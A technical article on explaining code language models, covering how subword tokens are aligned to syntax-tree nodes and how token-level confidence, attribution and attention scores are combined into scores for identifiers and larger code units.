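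*TokEval* (2026), a suite of tests for tokenizers, checks whether both edges of each leaf of the syntax tree coincide with token boundaries, in 15 programming languages. A second measure gives the share of identifiers that need more than one token. An identifier can be aligned with token boundaries and still be split into several tokens. For example, if we disregard leading spaces, GPT-2's tokenizer aligns six of the eight leaves in `def add_numbers(a, b):`, including `add_numbers`, which takes four tokens, and fails only on `)` and `:`.

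*LangMAP* (2026), a method that adapts tokenization to the language of the text, improved alignment with syntax-tree leaves in all 72 combinations of eight tokenizers and nine programming languages. The average gain was only 2.7 percentage points. The share of split identifiers fell by just 0.9 points, so most split names stayed split. These figures measure tokenizer output, not model performance. Explanation tools will need to handle split names and boundary-crossing tokens for some time.

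### Unusual divisions of the same text

Keeping the text fixed and changing only how it is split into tokens is a cleaner test than rewriting the code. Li and colleagues summarise two 2025 studies that did this. Zheng and colleagues, in *Broken Tokens?*, found that models trained to follow instructions often perform well on unusual tokenizations, even when the text is split into single characters, though their performance drops measurably. Wang and colleagues found that token boundaries chosen to confuse a model can make its predictions much worse, especially if it wasn't trained to follow instructions.

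All nine models in TokDrift had been trained to follow instructions. If they tolerate unfamiliar tokens as well as Zheng and colleagues' results suggest, their sensitivity probably comes more from unfamiliar code than from unfamiliar tokens. But average performance can drop only slightly even when many outputs change, because changes from wrong to right offset changes from right to wrong, as they do in TokDrift's accuracy figures. An explanation is about a single output, and how a name was split may have affected that output even if it makes little difference on average.

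## How is each token matched to a node of the syntax tree?

Explanation tools match tokens to the syntax tree by comparing each token's start and end positions with those of each leaf. Comparing the strings is less reliable because a tokenizer may change them. For example, the "uncased" tokenizer of BERT, an early Google language model, converts capital letters to lowercase.

A token that lies inside one leaf belongs to that leaf. The tool needs an alignment rule for a token that crosses a leaf boundary. In the example below, the choice of rule changes an identifier's score by a factor of eight.

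### The matching procedure

1. Tokenize the code, and keep each token's score together with its start and end in the text.
2. Parse the same text, and list the leaves of the syntax tree with their starts and ends.
3. Convert both sets of positions to the same unit. Tree-sitter counts bytes, while tokenizer libraries usually count characters.
4. For each token and each leaf, calculate how many characters they share.
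5. Apply the alignment rule, which assigns the token to one leaf, to several or to none.
6. Move up the tree. Each node above the leaves receives the tokens of everything below it, with each token counted once.

The calculation in step 4 is short. For a token t and a leaf l,

shared(t, l) = max(0, min(end_t, end_l) − max(start_t, start_l))

In the header `def add_numbers(a, b):`, the token `umbers` runs from position 9 to 15 and the leaf `add_numbers` from 4 to 15, so they share six characters. The token `):` runs from 20 to 22 and shares one character each with the leaves `)` and `:`. Tokens and leaves include their start position but not their end position, so the leaves `(` at 15–16 and `a` at 16–17 touch without overlapping.

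An alternative in step 6 is to pass scores up the tree instead of tokens. Palacio and colleagues do this in the worked example for ASTxplainer, the method in their 2023 paper. The parameter list of their counting function gets a score of 0.23, the average of its five leaves' scores. This approach is simpler, but a token that matched no leaf is then missing from every node above the leaves as well. Passing up scores can also count a token twice if two leaves under the same node both received it.

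### Mistakes in the positions

A program can easily mistake the parser's byte positions for character positions. Tessl's *position utilities*, a page on a Python library that converts between the two, gives the example `café = 'délicious'`. The letter `é` takes two bytes, so the equals sign is at byte 6 but character 5. A program that read 6 as a character position would find a space there. After the second `é`, it would be off by two, and the error would grow through the file without causing a crash. Converting everything to bytes is safer because some tokenizers split a character between two tokens.

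Leading spaces cause more trouble in ordinary code. GPT-2's token `␣add` starts at position 3, one character before the leaf `add_numbers`, so it fails a strict test of whether the token is inside the leaf. Only seven of the ten tokens in the header pass that test. If the tool trims the spaces first, nine pass and only `):` fails. Some tokenizers include the space in the positions they report and others don't, so the same matching code can work with one model and fail with another.

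Trimming corrects the token's position but not its score, because the probability of `␣b` is the probability of a space and a `b` together. *Lost in Space* (2025), a study of how models produce structured output, cites a 2024 finding by Pimentel and Meister that tokens with leading spaces complicate calculations of how surprising a word is. The same applies to identifiers. A low confidence score on `␣b` might mean that the model gave a higher probability to another name, or to no space after the comma.

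Tokenizers often add special tokens that mark the start or end of a text but correspond to no characters in it. Many libraries give these tokens the position 0–0. Under the formula above, they share no characters with any leaf, which is correct. But a program that only checks whether a token's start and end fall within a leaf would match them to the first leaf, `def`, and add their scores to the keyword's. Attention scores on the start token can be very large, so this mistake can dominate the result.

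The tokenizer cuts off any part of a file that exceeds the model's input limit. If the tool parses the whole file, the leaves after the cut have no tokens. Their scores should be left empty, because a zero would look like a measurement. If the tool parses only the part before the cut, the last function may be incomplete, and the parser then has to infer its structure from partial code.

### Four alignment rules

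We can write any alignment rule as a weight w(t, l), the fraction of token t's score that goes to leaf l. If we add up what each leaf receives, its score is

score(l) = Σ_t w(t, l) · s(t)

where s(t) is the score of token t. Other formulas than a sum are possible, but a sum makes the rules easy to compare.

**Containment** sets w to 1 if the token lies entirely inside the leaf and to 0 otherwise. ASTxplainer uses this rule when it looks for the tokens within each node's range.

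**Overlap** sets w to 1 for every leaf that shares at least one character with the token, so several leaves can each receive the token's full score.

**Priority** also begins with the leaves that the token touches, but gives the whole score to the most meaningful one. In TokenScope, Esmaeili and Fard treat a node as a candidate if it overlaps any part of the token. They choose between candidates using a fixed ranking that puts identifiers before delimiters such as brackets and commas.

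**Division by characters** splits a token's score among leaves in proportion to the characters each leaf shares with the token. Each leaf's weight is shared(t, l) divided by the number of the token's characters that belong to any leaf. This is a constructed option that no published tool appears to use. The closest precedent is *Follow-up Attention* (2022), which compares where programmers look with where a model attends. It records how long each character was visible to the programmer, because characters suit eye-tracking data better than tokens do, but doesn't divide a token's score among characters.

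Take the call to `factorial` from Li and colleagues again, and suppose an attribution method gives `.factor` a score of 0.7 and `ial` a score of 0.1. Counting from the dot, the positions are:

```
tokens:   .factor    0–7      ial         7–10
leaves:   .          0–1      factorial   1–10
```

The token `ial` is inside the identifier, so its 0.1 goes there under every rule. The rules differ only on `.factor`, which has one character in the dot and six in the name:

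| Rule | Score of `.` | Score of `factorial` | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | none | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Overlap | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Priority | none | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Characters | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The two tokens' scores add up to 0.8. Containment loses most of that and makes an important name look irrelevant. Overlap gives the name a reasonable score but counts the 0.7 again for the dot, so the scores no longer add up to the original total. Priority and division by characters both preserve the total because each token's weights add up to 1. A tool can check this by comparing the sum over the tokens with the sum over the leaves plus any unassigned score.

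The containment rule does less harm one level up the tree. If the call is written `math.factorial`, Tree-sitter puts `math`, the dot and `factorial` under an `attribute` node, which contains both tokens. A tool that applies the rule directly to this node recovers the 0.7, but a tool that passes scores up from the leaves does not.

Containment can also leave a node with no tokens. In one of Xu and colleagues' test cases, a function header contains `reverse_words(s)`, and Qwen3's tokenizer joins the opening bracket to the parameter to make `(s`, so the parameter `s` has no token. Short names after brackets are common in code, so containment is a poor choice for models whose tokenizers can join a bracket to a name.

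Priority seems the most practical rule for attribution scores on identifiers. The name after a dot or bracket usually carries more information than the punctuation, and a reader can easily understand what the tool did. However, the rule always favours names, so if a model depended on the bracket in `(s`, the explanation could never show it. Division by characters avoids a fixed ranking but assumes that every character matters equally, and nothing suggests that a model works that way. In `):`, neither leaf is clearly more meaningful, so it may be more honest to report the token as its own unit.

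Confidence scores need separate treatment because a probability can't be divided among characters. If the model gave `.factor` a probability of 0.7, the probability that the next character is a dot must be at least 0.7, since other continuations could also start with a dot. Dividing by characters would give the dot 0.1, which is too low. Copying 0.7 to both leaves, as overlap does, at least gives the dot a valid lower limit. For the name, the 0.7 also includes the model's confidence that a dot would come first.

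### Is alignment "never one-to-many"?

In the paper on ASTrust, the 2024 successor to ASTxplainer, Palacio and colleagues instead write that the alignment of tokens to leaves can be many-to-one or one-to-one, but "never one-to-many or many-to-many". In their example, the type name `float` is split into two tokens that both belong to the leaf `float`.

A token can span more than one leaf of the syntax tree, as GPT-2's tokens `):` and `."` do. This also happens with tokenizers trained on code. The one that Hugging Face trained on Python functions splits `__init__(` into `␣__`, `init` and `__(`, and the last of these contains both the end of an identifier and a bracket. The matching can also be many-to-many. The tokens `.factor` and `ial` together cover two leaves, `.` and `factorial`, and `factorial` is split across both tokens.

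ASTrust's own example probably contains a crossing. For the header `def countCharts(string, character):`, the diagram shows the closing bracket as a separate token with a confidence of 0.1, next to a leaf for the colon. The model was GPT-Neo 1.3B, which uses GPT-2's vocabulary, so its tokenizer would normally produce `):` as one token. The diagram may just be simplified, but it omits the case that would have contradicted the claim.

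Some matching rules give each token at most one leaf. Under containment, this is because leaves don't overlap and a token that crosses a leaf boundary is left unmatched. Under priority, it is because the tool keeps one candidate leaf and discards the others. In both cases, the limit comes from a decision by the tool's designers, not from a property of tokenizers.

Constrained decoding, which forces a model's output to follow a grammar, has to handle these tokens directly. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes that a model's token may cover several grammar tokens or only part of one. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) gives the example `r(4`, which contains the end of a name, a bracket and the start of a number. It also reports that the Outlines library, at the time, forbade such tokens when following a grammar. Forbidding them makes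 the alignment many-to-one, but it can change which output the model ranks highest, so it isn't a neutral way to prepare code for an explanation.

### Tools that do the matching

ASTAligner is a Python library from the Semeru lab, whose members include the creators of ASTxplainer. The lab released it in December 2024, according to *recent updates for ASTAligner* (2024), a feed from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. A user supplies a piece of code, its language and the name of a tokenizer, and the library returns a list of tokens for each node of the syntax tree. The library's description on PyPI, *AST-Alignment Tool*, lists 12 languages, including Python, Java, C and Rust, and six tokenizers, including those of GPT-2, Code Llama and Qwen.

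The description cites the ASTxplainer paper as background, but the library follows a different rule and returns all the tokens that overlap a node, not only those contained in it. For `.factorial`, the description implies that `.factor` appears in both the list for the dot and the list for the name. Adding up scores from the leaves' lists will therefore count tokens that cross a boundary more than once. An advantage is that higher nodes have their own lists. In the documentation's example, `x = y + z`, the node for the sum has `y`, `+` and `z`, and the node for the whole assignment has all five tokens once each.

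By default, ASTAligner leaves out whitespace and special tokens. This makes the printed tree easier to read, but it also removes those tokens' scores from the explanation. Whitespace can make up a large share of the tokens. PyPI's *Aligning BPE and AST* gives an example using another library, code_tokenizers, which combines GPT-2's tokenizer with Tree-sitter. In a two-line function that prints a greeting, six of the 15 tokens are line breaks or spaces, and the library marks them as not belonging to the tree.

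The same printout shows what happens when a library allows only one leaf per token. For the function's first line, `def foo():`, the output has rows for `def`, the identifier and `(`, but none for `)` or `:`. Evidently `():` is a single token in GPT-2, and the library matched it only to its first leaf, `(`. On the next line, the quotation marks around the greeting seem to share tokens with the brackets of the call, and the library matched both tokens to the brackets. A score for the string would therefore leave out its quotation marks.

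In TokenScope, the user selects the part of a model's output that is code, and the tool matches its tokens to the tree. The user then chooses one of five levels:

- **Token** shows every subword token separately.
- **Expression** groups tokens into literals, function calls, binary operations, indexing and similar units.
- **Statement** groups them into assignments, return statements and control-flow statements.
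- **Line** follows the line breaks in the code after formatting.
- **Block** covers function bodies, loops and conditional branches.

For the selected level, TokenScope shows average confidence scores and a heatmap of the attention between units. The line level doesn't depend on the syntax tree, since one statement can take up several lines and one line can hold several statements. Esmaeili and Fard include it because developers often read and debug code by line. The line level also avoids most alignment problems. For example, `.factor` and `ial` are on the same line regardless of which leaf they belong to. In general, the alignment rule matters less for larger units because fewer tokens cross their edges.

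Some methods need the opposite mapping, from leaves to tokens. *EyeMulator* (2025) trains code models to concentrate on the parts of a program that programmers look at. It gives each leaf a weight based on eye-tracking data and, if the leaf is split into several tokens, copies that weight to each one. Averaging the copies returns the original weight, but adding them would give a four-token name four times its original weight.

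Researchers can sometimes avoid split names by using only code whose tokens stay whole. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) examined attention in a model trained on Java, and compared this approach with using any code and recombining the pieces afterwards. The results were similar, which suggests that recombination does little harm to findings about a model's general attention patterns. This is weaker evidence about a single explanation, because the code can't be chosen to suit the tokenizer and losing even one token may remove important information.

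### Incomplete and invalid code

The procedure relies on the parser being able to read the code, but models often produce unfinished or wrong code, and people are especially likely to want an explanation for it.

Tree-sitter returns a tree even when the code is invalid. It puts the parts it can't interpret under an error node, and it may insert a leaf for a missing symbol, such as a closing bracket. The inserted leaf has zero width, so no token can match it. The documentation of `asts`, a PyPI package built on Tree-sitter, describes the nodes below an error node as a best effort that may be incorrect. The positions of the leaves are often still usable, but the expressions and statements above them may not be the ones the programmer intended.

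In the user study for ASTrust, all four pieces of code contained an error, and some of the errors were syntax errors such as a missing colon or bracket. Participants who saw a syntax tree of such code saw one that the parser had built partly by guesswork. Esmaeili and Fard warn that TokenScope's analysis of structure may fail on incomplete or invalid code, and the tool currently supports only Python.

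The end of unfinished code can also have more than one reading. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) points out that a partial output may contain partial grammar tokens, so the same characters can match several sequences of grammar tokens. If a model has written `x =` so far, the equals sign may be an assignment or the first half of `==`. Similarly, `ret` may be a variable or the beginning of `return`. Even a complete leaf can change its place in the tree. For example, `total` is an identifier on its own but becomes part of a function call once a bracket follows.

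A tool that colours code while the model is still writing must therefore reassign some scores. Waiting until the statement is complete avoids most of this reassignment. For code that remains invalid, the safest course is to keep the leaf scores, leave the nodes above an error without a score, and use lines as the larger units.

### One occurrence or all of them?

A syntax tree has a separate leaf for each place where a name appears. When a programmer asks how much a variable influenced the output, the question could be about one of those places or about all of them, and a tool has to choose. In this example, the name `r` appears seven times:

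```
def area(r):
    r = abs(r)
    return 3.14 * r * r

def double(r):
    return 2 * r
```

Tree-sitter produces seven identifier leaves with the text `r`. Five refer to the parameter of `area` and two to the parameter of `double`, a different variable. The tree doesn't link uses of a name to its definition. Finding those links is called name resolution, and it requires the language's scope rules, which determine where in a program a name is valid.

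Grouping leaves by their text would merge the two variables. It can also separate names that refer to the same library, such as `numpy` and `np` in code that uses `import numpy as np`. Python's built-in `symtable` module can identify which names in each function are parameters, local variables or global variables, which is enough for the example above. Attributes such as `self.total` are harder, because the object that `self` refers to may be known only when the program runs.

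Even correct name resolution may group too many tokens together. The second line of `area` replaces the value of `r`, so the two uses in the return statement read the new value rather than the one the caller supplied. An explanation of where the model found the value should probably keep these uses separate from the parameter in the header.

Whether to score each occurrence of a name separately or all of them together depends on what the score is for. Finding out which part of the code the model used requires a score for each occurrence, since the header and the return statement provide different information. Finding out whether the name itself mattered requires considering all occurrences together. With a removal method, masking only the `r` in the header leaves the name visible in the body, so the output may hardly change even if the name is important. Masking each occurrence in turn could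 therefore give seven low scores. The results of Li and colleagues for naming styles also concern names throughout a program, not single occurrences.

There is a good reason to keep confidence scores separate for each occurrence of a name. The model has to choose a name from many possibilities the first time it appears in generated code, but can copy it afterwards. A low score on the first occurrence may therefore mean only that other names were equally suitable, while a low score on a later one may point to a mistake. In the translation example of Li and colleagues, the model named the factorial function `comb` and later mistakenly referred to it as `combin`. Name resolution can't connect the two because `combin` has no definition, so a combined score for `comb` would leave out the incorrect occurrence.

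## How should the scores of several tokens be combined into one?

The right aggregation rule depends on what the scores measure. Probabilities multiply, while integrated gradients scores and Shapley values add. Attention weights have their own convention. Gradient magnitudes have no meaningful total, so no rule can preserve one. Many tools simply average the scores. The choice of rule can change a node's score by several orders of magnitude.

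### One parameter list, many scores

The diagram that explains ASTrust uses the function header `def countCharts(string, character):`. Its parameter list has seven tokens, which belong to five leaves:

| Leaf | Tokens | Confidence score of each token |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | `(` | 0.07 |
| `string` | `str`, `ing` | 0.4 |
| `,` | `,` | 0.5 |
| `character` | `char`, `acter` | 0.1 |
| `)` | `)` | 0.1 |

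The diagram gives each leaf the same score as its tokens. The node above them, `parameters`, could have any of these scores:

| Rule | Over the five leaves | Over the seven tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.234 | 0.239 |
| Median | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Maximum | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Geometric mean | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Product | 0.00014 | 0.0000056 |

In their diagram, Palacio and colleagues print 0.234 for the node, the mean over its leaves. But their formal definition uses the median, and they report in a footnote that their study did too. The median would give the node 0.1, less than half the printed score. The 2023 paper on ASTxplainer has the same mismatch. In both papers, the user can choose the average, median or maximum, so the diagram may show a different setting from the study. The diagram also doesn't show how a leaf's score is computed from its fragments, because the two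 fragments of each name have equal probabilities and any average gives the same result.

These rules measure different things. The maximum is the score of the easiest token, here a comma. It never falls as one moves up the tree, so nearly every complete function would score close to 1. The minimum is the score of the hardest token. The mean is the share of tokens we would expect to match if we drew one token from the model's distribution at each position, always after the real preceding code. None of the three is the probability of the parameter list.

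### Confidence scores multiply

The probability of several tokens in a row follows from the chain rule:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | c) = p(t₁ | c) × p(t₂ | c, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | c, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Here c is the code before the first token. Each score is already conditioned on the earlier tokens, so we only have to multiply the scores. The name `string` gets 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 rather than 0.4, and `character` gets 0.01 rather than 0.1. The whole parameter list gets 5.6 in a million. Multiplying the diagram's leaf scores instead gives a result 25 times too high, because each name has two tokens but its probability is counted only once.

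Palacio and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations depend on calibration, which means that tokens given a probability of 0.4 should be correct about 40% of the time. But calibrated token probabilities don't make their mean, 0.234, a calibrated probability for the node, because the chance that the model would write exactly this parameter list is 5.6 in a million.

Such a small number doesn't mean that the code is wrong, since many other parameter names would have worked equally well. A product also shrinks as the number of tokens grows. Ten tokens at 0.95 each have a product just below 0.6, which the 2023 paper treats as an acceptable level for its aggregated scores.

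The negative logarithm of a probability is its surprisal, and when probabilities are multiplied, their surprisals add. In base 2, the parameter list has a surprisal of 17.4 bits, of which `character` contributes 6.6, more than any other leaf. A tool can therefore show both the total and how much each leaf contributes.

The geometric mean is better for comparing units of different lengths. It averages the logarithms and converts the result back to a probability scale, which gives 0.18 for the parameter list. It is also more sensitive than the ordinary mean to a single very unlikely token. For nine tokens at 0.9 and one at 0.001, the ordinary mean is 0.81 and the geometric mean is 0.46. The second figure is more useful for warning a programmer about a doubtful name.

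### Where does a name end?

The product of a name's token probabilities is the probability that the text continues with those tokens, but it doesn't include the probability that the name ends there. Most tokenizers attach a space to the start of the word that follows it, so only the token after the name shows that the name has ended.

Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, give the example "I was a matron in France", where GPT-2 splits "matron" into `␣mat` and `ron`. With a plain product, "matron" can never score higher than "mat", even though it fits the sentence better. They also prove that the probabilities of all possible words can add up to more than 1. For example, if `␣mat` is certain and `ron` is certain to follow, "mat" and "matron" each get a probability of 1. The error also affects the next word. In "I was a mat in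 France", `␣in` gets a low score because it competes with `ron`, although the unlikely word is "mat".

Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, found the same problem independently. Both papers arrive at the same correction for a word w after a context c:

p(w | c) = p(tokens of w | c) × B(c, w) / B(c)

B is the probability that the next token starts a new word. The factor B(c, w) accounts for the end of w, and dividing by B(c) accounts for the previous word having already ended. A tool can get both by adding up probabilities the model has already computed, so the correction needs no extra model run.

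The correction could easily change which of two variable names looks more likely. Suppose a model gives `count` a probability of 0.6, followed by `er` with a probability of 0.7. The plain products are 0.6 for `count` and 0.42 for `counter`. But the name ends after `count` at most 30% of the time, so the complete name `count` has a probability of at most 0.18. If B(c) is 1 and the name nearly always ends after `er`, `counter` is more than twice as likely as `count`.

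Code needs its own definition of a boundary. Oh and Schuler count only tokens that start with a space, but a name in code often comes right before a bracket, dot or comma. Their version would push the score of `count` in `count(` towards zero because a space rarely follows. Pimentel and Meister leave the definition of a word to the researcher and describe a version in which punctuation also starts a new word. For Python identifiers, a boundary token would be any token that doesn't start with a letter, digit or underscore.

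Neither paper tested code. Pimentel and Meister repeated two kinds of linguistic analysis with corrected probabilities, and the earlier conclusions held, although some measurements changed significantly. Their corrected scores predicted people's reading times slightly better, while Oh and Schuler's predicted them worse. Oh and Schuler suspect that the two papers' statistical models explain the difference. The correction's effect on a single identifier could be much larger than these averages suggest, especially if the identifier's name is also the beginning of another plausible name.

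### Units that start or end inside a token

Pimentel and Meister's method assumes that no token crosses a word boundary. If we treat the dot and the name as separate units, the token `.factor` breaks that assumption, and no product of token probabilities gives the probability of `factorial`. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2025) solves this by calculating the probability of a string of bytes instead of one token sequence.

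Their example is the string "yummy", with a small vocabulary in which the normal tokens are `yum` and `my`. A longer text that begins with "yummy" may have different tokens. If the next letter is "u", the tokens could be `yum` and `myu`, and if the next two are "um", they are `yum`, `m` and `yum`. The product for `yum` and `my` leaves out both cases. Phan and colleagues call all three sequences cover encodings, and prove that the probability of a text beginning with the string is the sum of their probabilities. To find the cover encodings, their algorithm works backwards from the end of the string:

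1. Choose a starting point for the last token, and list the vocabulary entries that begin with the text from there to the end of the string.
2. Tokenize everything before that point in the usual way.
3. Combine the two, and discard any sequence that the tokenizer would never produce.
4. Repeat for each earlier starting point, and add up the probabilities of the sequences that remain.

A leaf's confidence score is then a ratio:

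p(leaf | text before it) = P(text up to the leaf's end) / P(text up to the leaf's start)

For example, a model writing `math.factorial` has just produced the token `math`. It gives `.factor` a probability of 0.7, all other tokens that start with a dot 0.2 in total, and everything else 0.1. The dot's probability is then 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. If `ial` follows `.factor` with a probability of 0.95, and no other tokens spell the same name, `factorial` has a probability of 0.7 × 0.95 / 0.9, or about 0.74. The scores of the two leaves, the dot and `factorial`, multiply to 0.665, as do the probabilities of `.factor` and `ial`. This is better than any alignment rule that copies or divides the token's 0.7, because each leaf gets a real probability and the product stays the same.

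The score for `factorial` still includes the probability of longer names such as `factorials`. Pimentel and Meister suggest excluding these names by adding up the probabilities of `factorial` followed by each character that could end the name.

The difference between token and byte probabilities can be large. In another example, from a diagram by Phan and colleagues, a function has a parameter named `aa` and the prompt ends in `return 5 + a`. The probability that a second `a` comes next is 0 as a token but 0.9 as a byte. The token probability is 0 because the tokenizer would normally have written `aa` as one token, as with the `)` cut off from `):`.

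Phan and colleagues tested their method on filling gaps in Python code with Code Llama 7B, using a prompt format that can end inside a token. With ten attempts per problem, the model solved 66.5% with ordinary token predictions and 84.3% with byte predictions. Token healing, a simpler fix that removes the last token of the prompt and lets the model write it again, reached 83.8%. Most of the improvement in writing code is therefore available without exact probabilities, but they matter more when scoring a leaf, because the probability is itself the result.

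The method can need several runs of the model to find the cover encodings, and its current implementation uses a lot of memory. It also sets to zero the small probability that trained models give to token sequences the tokenizer would never produce. An explanation tool could limit these drawbacks by using byte probabilities only for leaves whose edges fall inside a token.

### Attribution scores that add up

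Integrated gradients has a property called completeness, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, express as follows:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

The scores of all the input features add up to the change in output, F(x) − F(x′), where F(x) is the model's output for the real input and F(x′) is its output for the neutral baseline. Adding the scores of `␣add`, `_`, `n` and `umbers` therefore gives the share of this change assigned to the name `add_numbers`. If we averaged them instead, the scores of all the names and symbols would no longer add up to the change in output.

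Sundararajan and colleagues add up scores in this way for a model that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. Pairs of atoms joined by a bond accounted for 46% of the prediction score, and all other pairs together for −3%. A developer could similarly report how much of a code model's prediction score comes from the names in a function and how much from the operators.

Shapley values have the same property, also known as efficiency (*Integrated Gradient Correlation*, 2024), but the two methods can distribute the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of 0 and 0 and an input of 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while Shapley values give each number half. If the two numbers represented fragments of the same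 identifier, its total would be 1 under either method, but if they belonged to different identifiers, the methods would still disagree after merging. Completeness justifies adding the scores but doesn't show that the credit was divided correctly. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) need further conditions to single out integrated gradients, and they point to counterexamples to the original claims that it is unique.

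Scores may need to be combined within each token as well as across tokens. A model represents each token as a vector, often with thousands of numbers, and integrated gradients gives every number a score. *Inseq* (2023), a toolkit for explaining text generation, can first merge the scores of a word's fragments, number by number, and then merge the results into one score. The order of these steps makes no difference if both are sums, but it matters if a tool combines the scores within a vector by taking the vector's length. Taking the length also removes the signs, and the results no longer add up to the change in output.

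The output may also have several tokens, so an explanation of a two-token name written by the model needs to cover both. The scores for the two output tokens can be added if F is the logarithm of a probability, which *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) gives as a typical choice of output. The logarithm of the name's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, and the integrated gradients of a sum are the sum of the integrated gradients of its terms. If F is the plain probability, adding the two sets of scores doesn't explain the probability of the name.

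Completeness is only approximate in practice because software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the total with the change in output and using more steps if the two don't match. This check should come before any merging, since a 5% error in the total could be larger than the score of a short name.

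Other removal methods give less reason to add token scores. LIME fits a simple linear model, and the sum of its weights for a name's tokens is that model's estimate of the effect of removing the whole name. The code model may behave differently. If a method removes one token at a time and records each change, the sum of those changes can differ from the effect of removing the whole name at once, which has to be measured separately.

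### Attention weights and gradient magnitudes

Attention weights form a table in which each row adds up to 1 and shows how one token distributes its attention. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) converts this into a table for whole words, because BERT's tokenizer had split about 8% of the words in the paper's data. It adds the weights that go to the fragments of a word and averages the weights that come from them.

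Suppose a later token gives `char` a weight of 0.2 and `acter` a weight of 0.3. Adding these gives its attention to `character`, 0.5. Attention from `character` is averaged instead, so if `char` gives `string` a weight of 0.6 and `acter` gives it 0.2, the attention from `character` to `string` is 0.4. The attention from each word then still adds up to 1. If we added in both directions, the attention from a two-token name would total 2, and if we averaged in both, some totals would fall below 1.

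*Logion* (2023), a project that applies language models to ancient Greek texts, uses the same rule. The rule is sensible, but keeping the total at 1 doesn't make attention a measure of influence, so a merged score can be high even when the tokens have little effect on the output. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to a marker that separates passages of text. They also found that, from layer 5 onwards, slightly changing the attention to this marker would change BERT's output very little.

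The average may also suit BERT better than left-to-right code models, where only the last fragment of a name can attend to the whole name. Using only that fragment's row would also keep the total at 1, and might better reflect what the model does with the complete name. Clark and colleagues studied BERT, which reads in both directions, so their work doesn't show which method is better for left-to-right models.

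Plain gradients measure how sensitive the output is at one point, and these sensitivities don't add up to the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline input of 0. Taking the magnitude of each gradient also removes its sign. Adding the magnitudes for the fragments of a name therefore produces a number that grows with the number of fragments but isn't a share of the change in output.

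For gradient magnitudes, the maximum at least has a clear meaning, which is the output's sensitivity to the most sensitive fragment. Another option is to join the fragments' vectors into one long vector and take the length of its gradient, which is the square root of the sum of the squared magnitudes. This length measures how strongly the output could respond to a small change spread over the whole name, but it still tends to be higher for names with more tokens.

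### What a single score can hide

Even a justified sum favours long units. Ten tokens with attribution scores of 0.02 each add up to 0.2 and outrank a single token with 0.15. This ranking is correct for measuring how much the whole unit contributed, but it misleads a reader who wants to know where in the code the model's output depended most, because a long function body will usually outrank a short condition. Dividing by the number of tokens helps, but the result then depends on how the tokenizer split the names. Showing the number of tokens next to the sum lets the reader take length into account.

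Averaging token scores can hide a token that strongly affected the output. Suppose `is_not_valid` is split into `is`, `_not` and `_valid`, with attribution scores of 0, 0.8 and 0.1. The mean is 0.3, which looks moderate, although the output depended heavily on `_not`. The sum is 0.9, but it doesn't show which part of the name mattered either. For names like this one, a tool should let the user expand the merged score to see each token's score.

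Scores with opposite signs cancel in both sums and means. If one fragment of a name has a score of +0.5 and another −0.4, the name gets a total of 0.1 and looks almost irrelevant. In Sundararajan and colleagues' study of a network that grades eye disease, the edges of damaged areas in the retina had positive scores and the interiors had negative ones, which suggested that the network focused on the boundary. A single score for each damaged area would have hidden this. Adding absolute values avoids the cancellation but breaks completeness, so it is better to report the positive and negative totals separately.

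Averaging repeatedly up the tree creates another bias. In the `parameters` example, the mean of the leaves and the mean of the tokens differ by only 0.005, but the gap can be much wider. If a bracket has a confidence score of 0.1 and the six tokens in the name beside it each score 0.9, the mean over the tokens is 0.79 and the mean of the two leaf means is 0.5.

The gap grows with each level. Consider this line:

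```
total = price * quantity + shipping
```

Tree-sitter puts `total`, the equals sign and the whole right-hand side directly under the assignment. If a tool averages the scores of each node's children, `total` makes up a third of the assignment's score, while `price`, two levels further down, makes up only 1/27. Putting brackets around `price` would reduce its share further without changing what the line does. Averaging over all the tokens below a node avoids this dependence on depth, but longer names then count for more.

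## Does scoring a whole identifier at once give the same answer as adding up its pieces?

Scoring a whole identifier at once usually gives a different answer from adding up the scores of its pieces. To score `add_numbers` as one feature, a tool removes or replaces the whole name and measures how the output changes. It can also score `␣add`, `_`, `n` and `umbers` separately and add the results. If the name's effect depends on the rest of the code, the two scores can differ, and the sum then depends partly on how many tokens the name has.

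Scoring whole units also removes the need for an alignment rule. A tool that deletes `factorial` from the source text can tokenize what remains, so it never has to divide the token `.factor` between the dot and the name.

### Removing one fragment at a time

The simplest removal method takes out one feature at a time. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to measures of this kind, calls the resulting change in output the feature's leave-one-out contribution.

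Suppose a name has two fragments, and the model gives its original answer as long as it sees either of them. We score the output 1 for the original answer and 0 for anything else:

| Fragments left in the code | Output |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only the first | 1 |
| Only the second | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

If the model can use either of a name's two fragments, removing one alone changes nothing, so each scores 0. Removing both takes the output from 1 to 0, so the whole name scores 1. Adding the fragments' scores therefore makes the name look irrelevant, even though the output depended entirely on it. If the model needs both fragments, each scores 1, and their sum is twice the effect of removing the whole name.

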